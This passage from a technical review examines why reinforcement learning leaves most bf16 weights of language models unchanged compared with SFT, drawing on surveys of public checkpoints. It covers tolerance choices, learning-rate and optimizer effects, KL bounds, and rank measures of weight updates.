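Eurus-7b-kto has the highest unchanged share of the twelve models at the default tolerance, but only the sixth highest at $10^{-8}$. Its changed share rises from 4.0% to 28.2%, so the default tolerance missed about six out of every seven changed weights. The math-shepherd PPO model's unchanged share is 12 points higher than that of deepseek-math-7b-rl at $10^{-5}$, but almost 16 points lower at $10^{-8}$. The unchanged share of Tülu-3-8B-DPO falls by only about five points.

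The four models with the largest drops all descend from Mistral-7B. The tolerance hides changes only in weights below about 0.002 in magnitude, so the 29.7-point drop in the first row requires at least 29.7% of that model's weights to be this small. That is plausible only if the weights are narrowly spread around zero. If the weights of a matrix follow a bell curve, about 8% of them are below 0.002 when the standard deviation is 0.02, and about 48% when it is 0.003. The two ORPO models also descend from Mistral-7B but drop by less than four points, presumably because training moved their small weights by more than $10^{-5}$. Because the tolerance's effect depends on both the size of the weights and the size of the update, no fixed correction can convert one kind of count into the other.

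A later survey, *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), provides an independent check because it applied the $10^{-5}$ tolerance to two models that Zhu and colleagues had also measured. Both models were trained with GRPO from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. In DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, 77.4% of weights are unchanged under the tolerance and 53.8% under the exact match. In DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview, the tolerance gives 70.3% and the exact match 45.5%. The exact match therefore counts roughly twice as many weights as changed in the same files.

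For the SFT stage that produced their parent, however, both surveys report that 2.8% of weights were unchanged. This agreement would be expected from a large update, because almost every weight has moved well beyond either threshold and the choice between them makes little difference. A fixed tolerance therefore tends to exaggerate the contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning, since it raises the unchanged share for reinforcement learning but not for SFT.

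Other papers use different thresholds. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) say their measure follows Mukherjee and colleagues, but they use $10^{-6}$, so their results are best compared with the middle column of percentages above. Their main finding on sparsity is that the learning rate largely determines it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) counts a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of its matrix. No weight passed that threshold in either a full fine-tune of a 14B model or a LoRA run on a 32B model, and the paper concludes that reinforcement learning has no distinct "subnetwork" of updated weights.

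Despite that result, an exact comparison could find millions of changed values. A stored weight of 0.02 can change by as little as 0.00012, which is below the threshold of 0.0002 for a matrix with a standard deviation of 0.02. The strict threshold shows that no single weight moved far, but it can't help separate training methods if it returns zero for every run.

### Two surveys of public checkpoints

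The table below combines the two main surveys. The fixed-tolerance figures are from Mukherjee and colleagues, and the exact-match figures are from Zhu and colleagues.

| Training stage | Unchanged, tolerance of $10^{-5}$ | Unchanged, exact match |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6–15% (3 pairs) | 0.6%, 2.8% and 18.8% |
| Preference optimization (DPO, KTO, SimPO, ORPO) | 76.9–96.0% (6 pairs) | not surveyed |
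| Reinforcement learning | 68.5–86.0% (4 pairs) | 36.3–91.7% (12 pairs) |

The 68.5–96.0% range that Mukherjee and colleagues report for "RL" covers both of the lower rows, and its upper end comes entirely from preference optimization. The highest figure among the four reinforcement learning pairs is 86.0%, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and the FP8 format probably inflates it. Eight of the ten pairs in the reported range also appear in the tolerance table, and the range for those eight is 52.5–87.6% at a tolerance of $10^{-8}$.

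The 12 RLVR pairs measured by Zhu and colleagues are 11 public models and one training run of their own. The share of weights left unchanged varies widely, but much of the variation follows the parent model. Five models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B have between 36.3% and 53.8% of their weights unchanged. The two lowest are versions of NVIDIA's ProRL, which involved over 3,000 steps of training on mathematics, code, logic puzzles and other tasks. A model trained from the 7B version of the same distilled family has 61.7% unchanged. The five trained from Qwen3 checkpoints with 4 to 14 billion weights have 68.3–79.9%, and one trained from the 30B Qwen3 model has 91.7%. Zhu and colleagues' own run, which used DAPO on Qwen3-8B-Base, has 79.7%, almost the same as GT-Qwen3-8B-Base.

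Mukherjee and colleagues also noticed that larger models in a family tend to have higher sparsity, as with the 8B and 70B versions of Tülu 3. After reinforcement learning, 50% sparsity might therefore be ordinary for one parent model and surprisingly low for another, so the most useful comparison is with other models trained from the same parent.

Zhu and colleagues report one pair of models that comes close to a direct comparison of methods. UniReason-Qwen3-14B-think-SFT and UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL both started from Qwen3-14B-Base and trained on mathematics. SFT left 18.8% of the stored weights unchanged, and GRPO left 68.3% unchanged. Each weight started at the same value in both runs, with the same bf16 spacing, so weight size and number format can't explain the 50-point gap. Differences in learning rate or run length could explain part of it, because the comparison doesn't hold them fixed.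 Zhu and colleagues describe reinforcement learning sparsity as an order of magnitude higher than SFT sparsity, but the ratio for this pair is only 3.6.

In the exact-match survey, every SFT figure is below 19% and every RLVR figure is above 36%. A dividing line between those ranges would rest on only three SFT models. For one of them, a distilled model, the table lists the base only as "Qwen-1.5B". DeepSeek made that model from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. If the analysts subtracted the general Qwen2.5-1.5B instead, its 2.8% figure includes the effect of a long stage of mathematical pretraining.

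Wu and colleagues found models that any such cutoff would misclassify. With the fixed tolerance, MiniMath, which they list as an SFT model, has 60.4% of its weights unchanged, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B-GPG, a reinforcement learning model, has 46.5%. MiniMath has the same parent as DeepScaleR and DeepCoder, whose figures fall by about 24 points under an exact match. A similar fall would put MiniMath at about 36%, close to the two ProRL models. The survey also lists Qwen2.5-Math-7B as an SFT model, though Alibaba produced it by continued pretraining, so someone should check how MiniMath was trained before treating it as a clean counterexample.

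*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) describes a better-documented run from the same parent, in which SFT on answers to mathematics problems left 43.1% of weights within $10^{-5}$ of their original values after 400 steps and 29.0% after 2,800. Both figures are above the 6–15% that Mukherjee and colleagues reported for SFT. SFT on the model's own answers can leave a much higher share of weights unchanged, and DPO on unfamiliar data can leave a much lower share than the table suggests. An unchanged share of roughly 20% to 60% is therefore weak evidence for either method without reference runs from the same parent.

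### Problems in the first survey

The main table in the paper by Mukherjee and colleagues most likely lists a correct number beside the wrong pair of models. It gives 86.5% for Llama-3-Instruct-8B-SimPO, but the tolerance table gives 76.4% for that model and 86.5% for Llama-3-Base-8B-SFT-SimPO.

The paper's headline claim that at least 68.5% of weights remain unchanged in all its reinforcement learning models leaves out mistral-orpo-alpha, which appears only in the appendix and has 53.2% unchanged. Including it widens the range at the default tolerance to 53.2–96.0%. The abstract gives the range of weights changed by training as 5–30%, which is also slightly too narrow for the main table, since 31.5% changed in deepseek-math-7b-rl. There is still a large gap between these models and the three SFT models, but "at least 70% unchanged" isn't a safe rule for recognizing reinforcement learning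 or preference optimization.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (Balashov, 2025) gives the same 5–30% range for the same algorithms and largely the same models, and the same breakdown of the PRIME run, so it shouldn't count as an additional survey.

### Doing the count

The code below assumes that `parent` and `child` hold the two sets of weights and that `names` lists the matrices present in both with the same shape.

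```python
changed = within_tol = total = 0

for name in names:
    a = parent[name].to(torch.bfloat16)
    b = child[name].to(torch.bfloat16)
    c = (a != b).sum().item()
    t = ((a.float() - b.float()).abs() <= 1e-5).sum().item()
    print(name, 1 - c / a.numel())
    changed += c
    within_tol += t
    total += a.numel()

print("exact match:", 1 - changed / total)
print("tolerance 1e-5:", within_tol / total)
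```

1. **Use the exact match as the main result.** Record the $10^{-5}$ figure as well, because many published numbers use it. For the DPO stage of Tülu 3 8B, the code should give about 76% and 81%.
2. **Keep the result for every matrix.** A whole-model figure of 80% could mean that every matrix is 80% unchanged, or that a fifth of the model changed completely and the developer froze the rest.
3. **Count the matrices with no changes at all.** *SparseRL-Sync* reports this number separately from the share of changed weights. An unchanged normalization vector is unremarkable in bf16. If all the large matrices of one type are identical to the parent's, the developer probably excluded them from training.
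4. **Add up the counts before dividing.** The code does this, so each weight has equal influence on the final figure.
5. **Report the total with and without the vocabulary matrices.** With the OLMo-2 model's proportions, if they are 95% unchanged and everything else is 70% unchanged, the overall figure is 77%.

Some papers average the percentages instead of adding up the counts. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, calculates the sparsity of each linear matrix and takes the plain average. Small matrices then count as much as large ones. Suppose the four attention matrices in a layer of the OLMo-2 model, which hold a quarter of the layer's weights, are 90% unchanged, and the three MLP matrices are 70% unchanged. Adding up the counts gives $0.25 \times 90\% + 0.75 \times 70\% = 75\%$, while averaging the seven percentages gives 81.4%.

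A small tolerance can still help if one of the files may have passed through fp16 and back. That conversion preserves most bf16 values exactly but can slightly alter weights below about 0.000008 in magnitude. A tolerance of $10^{-7}$ absorbs those errors and otherwise barely changes the count. In the twelve models that Mukherjee and colleagues recounted, raising the tolerance from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ increased the unchanged share by at most 0.03 points.

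## Why reinforcement learning leaves most stored weights unchanged

The experiments suggest that updates are sparse mainly because small optimizer steps disappear in bf16 rounding. If so, a sparse update is mainly evidence of a low learning rate, which a developer can use with any training method. Training on the model's own answers probably also contributes by making successive steps cancel. If that were the main cause, a sparse update would be evidence about where the data came from.

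### Training on the model's own answers

Mukherjee and colleagues argue for the data explanation. They propose that training on responses the model is already likely to generate should change the weights little, whether the training uses SFT or reinforcement learning. They tested this with supervised training on the model's own answers and preference training on answers it was unlikely to generate.

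| Model | Method | Source of the responses | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RFT | the model's own correct answers | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RAFT++ (repeated rounds of RFT) | the model's own correct answers | 69.4% |
| Tülu 3 8B | SFT | other sources | 6.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | similar to the data from its SFT stage | 81.4% |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | DPO | unfamiliar, according to the paper | 7.7% |

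The RFT result is the best evidence for their view. RFT is a supervised method, yet it left 91.2% of weights unchanged, more than any of the four reinforcement learning stages in the same paper. An investigator who took that figure as a sign of reinforcement learning would be wrong. However, the paper doesn't give the learning rate or number of steps for this run, so a short run with a low learning rate could also explain the result.

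RAFT++ doesn't fit the explanation as well. It samples new answers as the model changes, so its data stay closer to the current model than data from a single round of RFT. If this closeness were the main factor, RAFT++ should leave at least as many weights unchanged as RFT, but the share it leaves unchanged is about 22 percentage points lower. The number of steps or the learning rate must have mattered too.

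The paper's table gives 7.7% for Zephyr, but its text gives 6.8%, which is also the figure for the Tülu SFT model. The table has a second 6.8% row, listed as DPO on the same Llama SFT model, which is probably a copy of the SFT row with the wrong method. This hardly affects the argument, because both Zephyr figures are below 8%.

The measured share of unchanged weights could depend heavily on which parent model is subtracted. Mukherjee and colleagues use Zephyr as an example of DPO without an earlier SFT stage, but Zephyr's developers did fine-tune Mistral-7B on conversations before running DPO. If the analysis subtracted the original Mistral-7B, Zephyr's figure of 7% unchanged reflects both stages and is weak evidence about DPO alone. This explanation is plausible because the paper's other preference-trained descendants of Mistral-7B have 53–96% of their weights unchanged. Subtracting Zephyr's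 own SFT checkpoint would show whether it is correct.

One of those descendants, mistral-orpo-beta, is a counterexample to the data explanation. It was trained on outside preference data with no earlier SFT stage to make that data familiar. If the explanation were right, its update should be dense, but 76.9% of its weights are unchanged.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether the sparsity comes from the KL penalty, an optional part of GRPO that discourages drift from a reference model. In GRPO runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 69.8% of weights were unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. This one-point difference is too small to explain the contrast with SFT.

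Miahi and Belilovsky varied how on-policy the data were by reusing each batch of answers for up to 32 optimizer steps. The share of weights unchanged after a single step fell only from about 99.4% to 98.7%. Even the oldest answers came from a recent version of the same model, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with another model's answers.

### Dense gradients and small steps

Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights had a nonzero gradient at each GRPO step, yet about 99% also kept the same bf16 value. The optimizer computed updates for nearly all the weights, but most of these updates were too small to change the stored values.

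Their main experiments used a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$. An Adam step is usually about as large as the learning rate, so it can reliably change a stored weight only if the weight's magnitude is below about $256 \times 3 \times 10^{-6} \approx 0.00077$. In the six Qwen, Llama and Gemma models they examined, about 96% of weights were larger than that, and the median magnitude was about 0.012.

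*SparseRL-Sync* provides a more direct test because it compares the same updates in several number formats. In its GRPO run on a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model, the updates changed almost every weight in 32-bit, 2.4% in fp16, 0.61% in bf16 and almost none in FP8. The data, loss and optimizer were the same in every case, so only the format can explain the differences. Four other reinforcement learning setups, including an agentic one, showed almost the same gap between 32-bit and bf16.

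As expected, the share of unchanged weights fell steadily as Miahi and Belilovsky raised the learning rate from $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $5 \times 10^{-6}$. It was still above 97% after 32 steps at the highest rate, but 32 steps is a small fraction of a normal training stage.

Rounding could also explain the result of an experiment that seems to support the idea of a special "subnetwork". Mukherjee and colleagues noted which weights had changed by the end of a training run, then repeated the run with all the others frozen. The two final models agreed on 94.0% of weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME to within $10^{-5}$, and on all of them to within $10^{-4}$. The researchers concluded that the frozen weights play little role in training.

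In ordinary mixed-precision training, however, the model computes its outputs with bf16 weights. If a weight never moves far enough to change its bf16 value, that movement can't affect the output, and freezing the weight should make almost no difference. The experiment would therefore have a similar result whether those weights received no gradient or many small updates that rounding hid.

### How far a weight moves during a whole run

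A simple calculation shows how much the learning rate could explain. Suppose that every Adam step moves a weight by the learning rate $\eta$, up or down at random. After $T$ steps, most of the movements have cancelled, and the typical distance from the starting point is

$$\eta \sqrt{T}.$$

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 1,200 optimizer steps at a constant learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Since $\sqrt{T} \approx 35$, a weight would typically move by about $35 \times 10^{-6}$, or 0.000035. A weight of 0.02 has to move by 0.00006 to change its bf16 value, so it would probably stay the same. At $2 \times 10^{-5}$, a rate more common in SFT, the typical movement over the same number of steps would be 0.0007, more than ten times the threshold.

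The same calculation can give an approximate figure for a whole model. The table below assumes that the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.018, which gives a median size of 0.012, as in the models Miahi and Belilovsky examined. It also assumes that the optimizer keeps a precise copy of the weights.

| Learning rate | Typical movement after 1,200 steps | Estimated share unchanged in bf16 |
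|---|---|---|
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.000017 | 78% |
| $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.000035 | 61% |
| $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.00017 | 18% |
| $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.0007 | 5% |

These estimates cover much of the range in the public checkpoints, where the exact-match figures are 36–92% for RLVR and 0.6–19% for SFT. The calculation does not depend on the loss or the source of the responses, so the learning rate alone can produce a contrast about as large as the one between the two methods. Real runs also differ in the sizes of their weights, learning rate schedules and gradients.

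The assumption about random directions matters because small steps produce a sparse update only if they also largely cancel. If all 1,200 steps at $10^{-6}$ went the same way, a weight would move by 0.0012, and only weights of about 0.5 or more would keep their stored values. The update would then be almost completely dense despite the low learning rate.

*Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports some evidence that this happens in reinforcement learning. The paper compares each new gradient with the running average of earlier gradients. The cosine between them was −0.007 in reinforcement learning, so the new gradient was almost unrelated to the earlier ones. In SFT it was 0.997, so they pointed in almost the same direction. That SFT figure is surprisingly high for gradients from different batches, and it would be good to see it repeated on other models.

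SFT repeatedly trains the model towards a fixed set of responses, so many steps can push a weight in the same direction. In GRPO, the advantages within each group sum to zero, and the responses change as the model does, so successive steps are more likely to cancel. This is probably how on-policy data help leave weights unchanged. If so, two runs with the same learning rate could leave different shares of weights unchanged because of their data.

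### Whether small steps accumulate

The calculation above assumes mixed-precision training, in which small steps accumulate in a 32-bit "master" copy of the weights. Pure bf16 training has no such copy. If a weight is 0.02 and a step adds $10^{-6}$, the result rounds back to the original value, so the weight stays the same no matter how many times the step is repeated.

Comparing consecutive steps doesn't reveal whether a developer trained in pure bf16 or kept 32-bit master weights. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights were unchanged per step in pure bf16, and more than 99.4% in a run with 32-bit master weights. The two systems should differ much more over a whole training stage. If the weights follow the bell curve from the table and no step is larger than the learning rate, pure bf16 training at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ could change only weights with magnitudes below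 about 0.0005, which make up about 2% of the model, no matter how long training lasts.

Pure bf16 training could also make SFT look like reinforcement learning. At a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, steps of the usual size could change only weights with magnitudes below about 0.008, which would leave two-thirds of the model unchanged. If some steps were twice as large, about 39% would remain unchanged. Both figures are within the range for public RLVR models and far above the 5% estimate for the same learning rate with master weights. Pure bf16 training is worth checking for when a small team with limited memory trained the model, because it needs less memory.

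The public RLVR models were probably trained with master weights. Between 8% and 64% of their stored weights changed, and most of these figures are too high for pure bf16 training at a learning rate near $10^{-6}$.

### The KL bound on each step

Zhu and colleagues combine several of these ideas in their Three-Gate Theory. According to the theory, on-policy training limits the size of each step, the pretrained model's structure influences the step's direction, and bf16 rounding hides the smallest changes.

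The first part is a bound based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose that one training step changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + \Delta$. At $\Delta = 0$, the divergence between the new and old models is zero, which is its minimum, so its first derivative is also zero. For a small step, the leading term is therefore quadratic:

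$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\theta+\Delta} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top} F \Delta.$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to changes in the weights. Let $\mu$ be the weakest response in any direction that the step uses. Then

$$\Delta^{\top} F \Delta \ge \mu \lVert\Delta\rVert^2.$$

If the divergence is at most $K$, combining the two expressions gives

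$$\lVert\Delta\rVert \le \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}},$$

up to a correction that vanishes as the step becomes small. A limit on how much the outputs change thus becomes a limit on how much the weights change.

$K$ should be small because reinforcement learning with a KL penalty favours better responses among those the model already produces. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal next distribution multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(R/\beta)$, where $R$ is the reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Zhu and colleagues prove that a small step towards this target distribution changes the model, in KL divergence, by no more than about its original distance to the target. The target of SFT on outside examples can be much farther away.

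DAPO has no KL penalty, so its bound on divergence comes from clipping. The loss clips the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, usually to the range from 0.8 to 1.28. If every ratio stayed within $1 \pm \varepsilon$, the divergence from a small step would be of order $\varepsilon^2$. Clipping doesn't strictly keep the ratios within these limits, because it removes the incentive to push a ratio further beyond the limit, but an update based on other tokens can still do so.

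The bound is reasonable for a single step, but it is a weak explanation of sparsity. It limits the total size of the update but not how many weights change, and a million tiny changes can have the same total size as one large change. The bound also applies to one step at a time, and a run with thousands of steps can move the model much farther. In Zhu and colleagues' own DAPO run, the KL divergence from the starting model rises steadily during training.

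The bound also depends on $\mu$. Suppose $K = 0.0002$ and the model has only two directions, with responses of 4 and 0.01. The bound allows the weights to move $\sqrt{0.0004/4} = 0.01$ in the first direction and $\sqrt{0.0004/0.01} = 0.2$ in the second. They can move 20 times as far in the second direction because the outputs are much less sensitive to it. Zhu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning favours these low-response directions, where the KL bound is loosest.

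### What the geometry and precision parts add

Pretraining gives each weight matrix a few directions with large singular values. Zhu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning tends to leave these directions alone and change the matrix elsewhere, which would help preserve the model's existing behaviour. Part of their evidence is that the changed weights overlap less than expected with principal weights.

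Precision is the third part. Zhu and colleagues say that rounding amplifies the visible sparsity but isn't its underlying cause. They point out that their training software keeps optimizer states and accumulated gradients in 32-bit format, so small changes aren't lost. They conclude that reinforcement learning must consistently tend to concentrate its larger changes in particular places.

Zhu and colleagues are right that rounding alone isn't a sufficient explanation, since steady movement would eventually change a weight's stored value. But the random-step calculation gives a high share of unchanged weights using only small steps that cancel, with every weight moving the same typical distance and no region of the matrix preferred. A sparsity figure therefore can't establish the regional preference they propose. Evidence for it has to come from where the changes occur, after accounting for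 how much more easily small weights change their bf16 values.

The paper's own test of precision fits either view. Increasing the learning rate in reinforcement learning removed most of the sparsity, as expected if many weights had been moving by less than the rounding threshold. The paper doesn't give the percentage of weights that still didn't change, so we can't compare the result with SFT at the same learning rate.

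### Small changes in behaviour and dense changes in weights

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied changes in a model's outputs as well as its weights. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for both SFT and GRPO. For a similar improvement on the new task, GRPO, which had no explicit KL penalty, changed the model's output distribution less than SFT and did less damage to its earlier abilities.

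One possible explanation is that on-policy sampling favours solutions already close to the model's behaviour. In a small image-classification experiment, researchers calculated which set of correct labels required the smallest change in output probabilities. SFT on those labels preserved earlier abilities even better than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning also matched that model's trade-off between learning and forgetting. In these experiments, the choice of training targets mattered more than whether the model was trained with SFT or reinforcement learning.

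This supports the idea that on-policy data limit changes in behaviour, but the 32-bit results show that on-policy data alone don't explain why weight updates are sparse. According to Zhu and colleagues, Shenfeld and colleagues found that sparsity mostly vanished with 32-bit storage, while task performance didn't improve. Miahi and Belilovsky describe the same result more strongly, saying that sparsity vanished completely and performance was identical. On either description, a model can learn the same task from on-policy data with a dense update.

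Shenfeld and colleagues also looked for a predictor of how much a model forgets. Neither the number of changed weights nor the size of the weight difference predicted forgetting consistently across their experiments. KL divergence on the new task was a better predictor, explaining about 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. So if 80% of a model's weights are unchanged, that doesn't mean training preserved 80% of its earlier behaviour, or even that its behaviour changed little.

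### The effect of the optimizer

If on-policy data determined the number of changed weights, changing the optimizer should have little effect. In their 2026 study, Mukherjee and colleagues tested GRPO with four optimizers:

- **SGD** (stochastic gradient descent) multiplies each gradient by the same learning rate.
- **SGD with momentum** applies that rate to a running average of gradients.
- **RMSProp** divides each weight's gradient by its recent size.
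- **AdamW**, the usual choice for language models, combines momentum with this scaling.

| Model and task | AdamW | RMSProp | SGD with momentum | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 91.30% | 86.47% | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 91.09% | 86.43% | 99.94% | 99.94% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, code | 92.01% | not tested | not tested | 99.94% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, varied reasoning tasks | 86.69% | not tested | not tested | 99.84% |

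AdamW and RMSProp changed 8–14% of weights, while both forms of SGD changed less than 0.2%. Momentum made almost no difference, so the important factor must be whether the optimizer scales each weight's step separately.

Suppose one weight has a typical gradient of 0.001 and another 0.000001. AdamW divides each gradient by its usual size, so both weights can move by about the learning rate. SGD moves the second weight only a thousandth as far as the first. With SGD, the stored values of a few weights with large gradients can change while rounding hides the changes to almost all the others.

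SGD did train the models, so failed training doesn't explain this result. On Qwen3-8B, average scores across six benchmarks were 55.8 for SGD and 55.6 for AdamW when answers were limited to 3,000 tokens, and 70.0 and 69.5 when the limit was 8,000. SGD needed a much larger learning rate, so learning rates in training configurations aren't comparable between the two optimizers.

*Do We Need Adam?* (ICML 2026) describes a larger effect in its abstract than in its full results. The abstract reports that SGD changes fewer than 0.02% of weights, more than 1,000 times fewer than AdamW, while the introduction gives a range of 0.02–0.46% and a difference of up to nearly 500 times. In the table above, only the Qwen3-8B runs are below 0.02%. The effect is still very large, since the same reinforcement learning method can change about one weight in eleven or one in several thousand, depending on the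 optimizer.

Most developers use AdamW or a similar optimizer, so SGD probably doesn't explain many public checkpoints. But because SGD can leave many more weights unchanged, a much higher unchanged share isn't necessarily evidence of more on-policy data or gentler training. If more than 99% of weights are unchanged after a full reinforcement learning stage, possible explanations include SGD, pure bf16 training and a very short run.

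### The effect of longer training

In the random-step calculation, the typical movement grows with the square root of the number of steps, so quadrupling the steps has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. A run of 4,800 steps at $10^{-6}$ would leave an estimated 40% of weights unchanged, compared with 61% after 1,200 steps.

The two long ProRL runs each left less than 40% of weights unchanged, the lowest shares among the five models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. In Zhu and colleagues' own run from the same model, the number of changed weights was still growing between 240 and 1,200 optimizer steps.

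Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the share of unchanged weights falls mainly early in training, because it levelled off at around 80% in PRIME. Their main evidence from a longer run is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but the FP8 format probably inflates its unchanged share. The ProRL models provide better evidence about long runs, which suggests that the share can keep falling well below 80%.

The count of changed weights can also level off because a falling learning rate makes late steps too small to change many more weights, or because later steps change the same weights again. In the *SparseRL-Sync* GRPO run, about half of the weights that changed at the first comparison point had already changed earlier, and this rose to roughly three-quarters by the tenth. A plateau therefore doesn't show that training updates only a fixed set of weights.

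### On-policy distillation and SFT with small steps

On-policy distillation helps test the data explanation because it combines on-policy data with a teacher's feedback on every token. If on-policy data were the only important factor, on-policy distillation should produce updates about as sparse as RLVR's.

*On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared the methods on Qwen3-8B. SFT left 8.1% of bf16 weights unchanged, on-policy distillation left 51.6%, and RLVR left 77.2%. The distillation figure stayed between 48.6% and 57.1% when the teacher's size, the student's size or the training data changed. On-policy distillation therefore changed about half as many weights as SFT and about twice as many as RLVR. It may change more than RLVR because feedback on every token produces more consistent gradients than a single reward for the whole answer.

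*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* reports a matched comparison of on-policy distillation and SFT on fixed data, both starting from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. With a fixed tolerance of $10^{-5}$, distillation left 83.04% of weights unchanged and SFT left 26.63%. Distillation also changed fewer weights than SFT with exact equality and with several other thresholds, so the tolerance didn't create the difference.

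The same comparison also measured the overall size of each update relative to the original weights, which was 0.0488% for on-policy distillation and 0.8280% for SFT, about 17 times as large. With those sizes, the bell-curve calculation predicts that about 89% and 21% of weights stay unchanged. These estimates are rough, partly because they use exact bf16 equality and assumed weight sizes, but they are fairly close to the measured 83% and 27%. Most of the difference in sparsity may therefore come from how far the weights moved. This does not explain why on-policy distillation moved them so much less.

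The learning rate may explain why RLVR updates are usually sparser than SFT updates. A direct test would be to train the same parent with SFT on its own correct answers and, separately, on another model's answers, both at $10^{-6}$, with the same optimizer, precision and number of steps. If both updates were about as sparse as an RLVR update, the learning rate would explain most of the usual difference. If only the run on the model's own answers were sparse, the source of the data would matter independently of the learning rate. Repeating both runs at $2 \times 10^{-5}$ would show whether on-policy data can keep an update sparse at a higher learning rate.

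## Measuring the rank and spectrum of the update

The share of unchanged weights depends heavily on the learning rate, so a measurement that doesn't would be useful. The spectrum of $\Delta W$ looks promising because multiplying every entry of $\Delta W$ by ten also multiplies every singular value by ten, which leaves their proportions the same.

Researchers measure two different things under this name, though. One is the list of singular values of $\Delta W$ itself. The other is how the singular values of $W$ change between the parent and the trained model. A small example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose training rotates a matrix's outputs by about 37°:

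$$W_{\text{before}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},\quad W_{\text{after}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.6 & -0.6 \\ 1.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix},\quad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} -0.4 & -0.6 \\ 1.2 & -0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A rotation doesn't change how far a matrix stretches its inputs, so $W_{\text{after}}$ still has singular values 2 and 1, the same as $W$. Even so, $\Delta W$ has singular values 1.26 and 0.63, and its overall size is 1.41, compared with 2.24 for $W$. If training had instead raised the top-left entry from 2 to 2.2, $\Delta W$ would be small and have rank 1, and all of it would appear as a change in the spectrum of $W$.

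### Three measures of rank

Suppose a 5×5 weight difference has singular values 6, 2, 1, 1 and 0.0001.

**Numerical rank** is the number of singular values above a cutoff. By default, NumPy and PyTorch set the cutoff to the largest singular value times the larger dimension of the matrix times the relative precision of the number format. In 32-bit arithmetic, the cutoff here is about 0.0000036, so the numerical rank is 5. With a cutoff of 0.001, it would be 4.

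**Stable rank** compares the total squared size with the largest singular value:

$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2} = \frac{36+4+1+1}{36} \approx 1.17.$$

**Effective rank** uses entropy, which measures how evenly the values are spread:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

The shares $p_i$ are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and almost zero. Their entropy is 1.09, so the effective rank is $e^{1.09} \approx 2.97$. Some papers compute the shares from squared singular values, which would give 1.71 here, so two published figures are comparable only if they use the same definition.

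If $k$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, all three measures equal $k$. For other spectra, they can differ greatly.

### Why a numerical rank of 99% says little

Mukherjee and colleagues report that the weight updates from reinforcement learning have about 99% of the maximum possible rank. Almost any stored update would give a similar figure, so it is little evidence that the update is spread over the whole matrix.

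Changing a small share of a matrix's entries can be enough to produce a full-rank update. Changing only the diagonal of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix does so while altering 0.02% of its entries. If the changes are in random positions, altering about 0.2% of the entries is usually enough, because each row and column then almost certainly contains at least one change. Reinforcement learning typically changes at least 8% of the stored weights. In *GeoRA*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared dense random noise with noise in which most entries were zero and found that the two spectra were nearly indistinguishable.

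Rounding has the same effect. Even if the true update has rank 1, saving the model in bf16 adds a small error to many entries. These errors have no common pattern, so they contribute a little in every direction and push thousands of singular values above the default cutoff.

### One large value and a long tail

The full list of singular values is more informative than the rank alone. To justify GeoRA, a version of LoRA they designed for RLVR, Zhang and colleagues examined the weight difference produced by ordinary full-parameter RLVR. They describe its spectrum as "compressible" and heavy-tailed, like that of pretrained weights, with a few leading directions accounting for most of the magnitude. They plot no SFT update for comparison, so the result doesn't show whether this spectrum distinguishes RLVR from other methods.

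Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, found a similar shape in several public models. In almost every linear layer, the first singular value is much larger than the others, the next few fall quickly, and the rest decline almost linearly. However, they report that the values after the first account for almost all of the update's squared size. Like Zhang and colleagues, they call this spectrum heavy-tailed, but they use the term to mean that the tail is important, while Zhang and colleagues emphasize the leading values.

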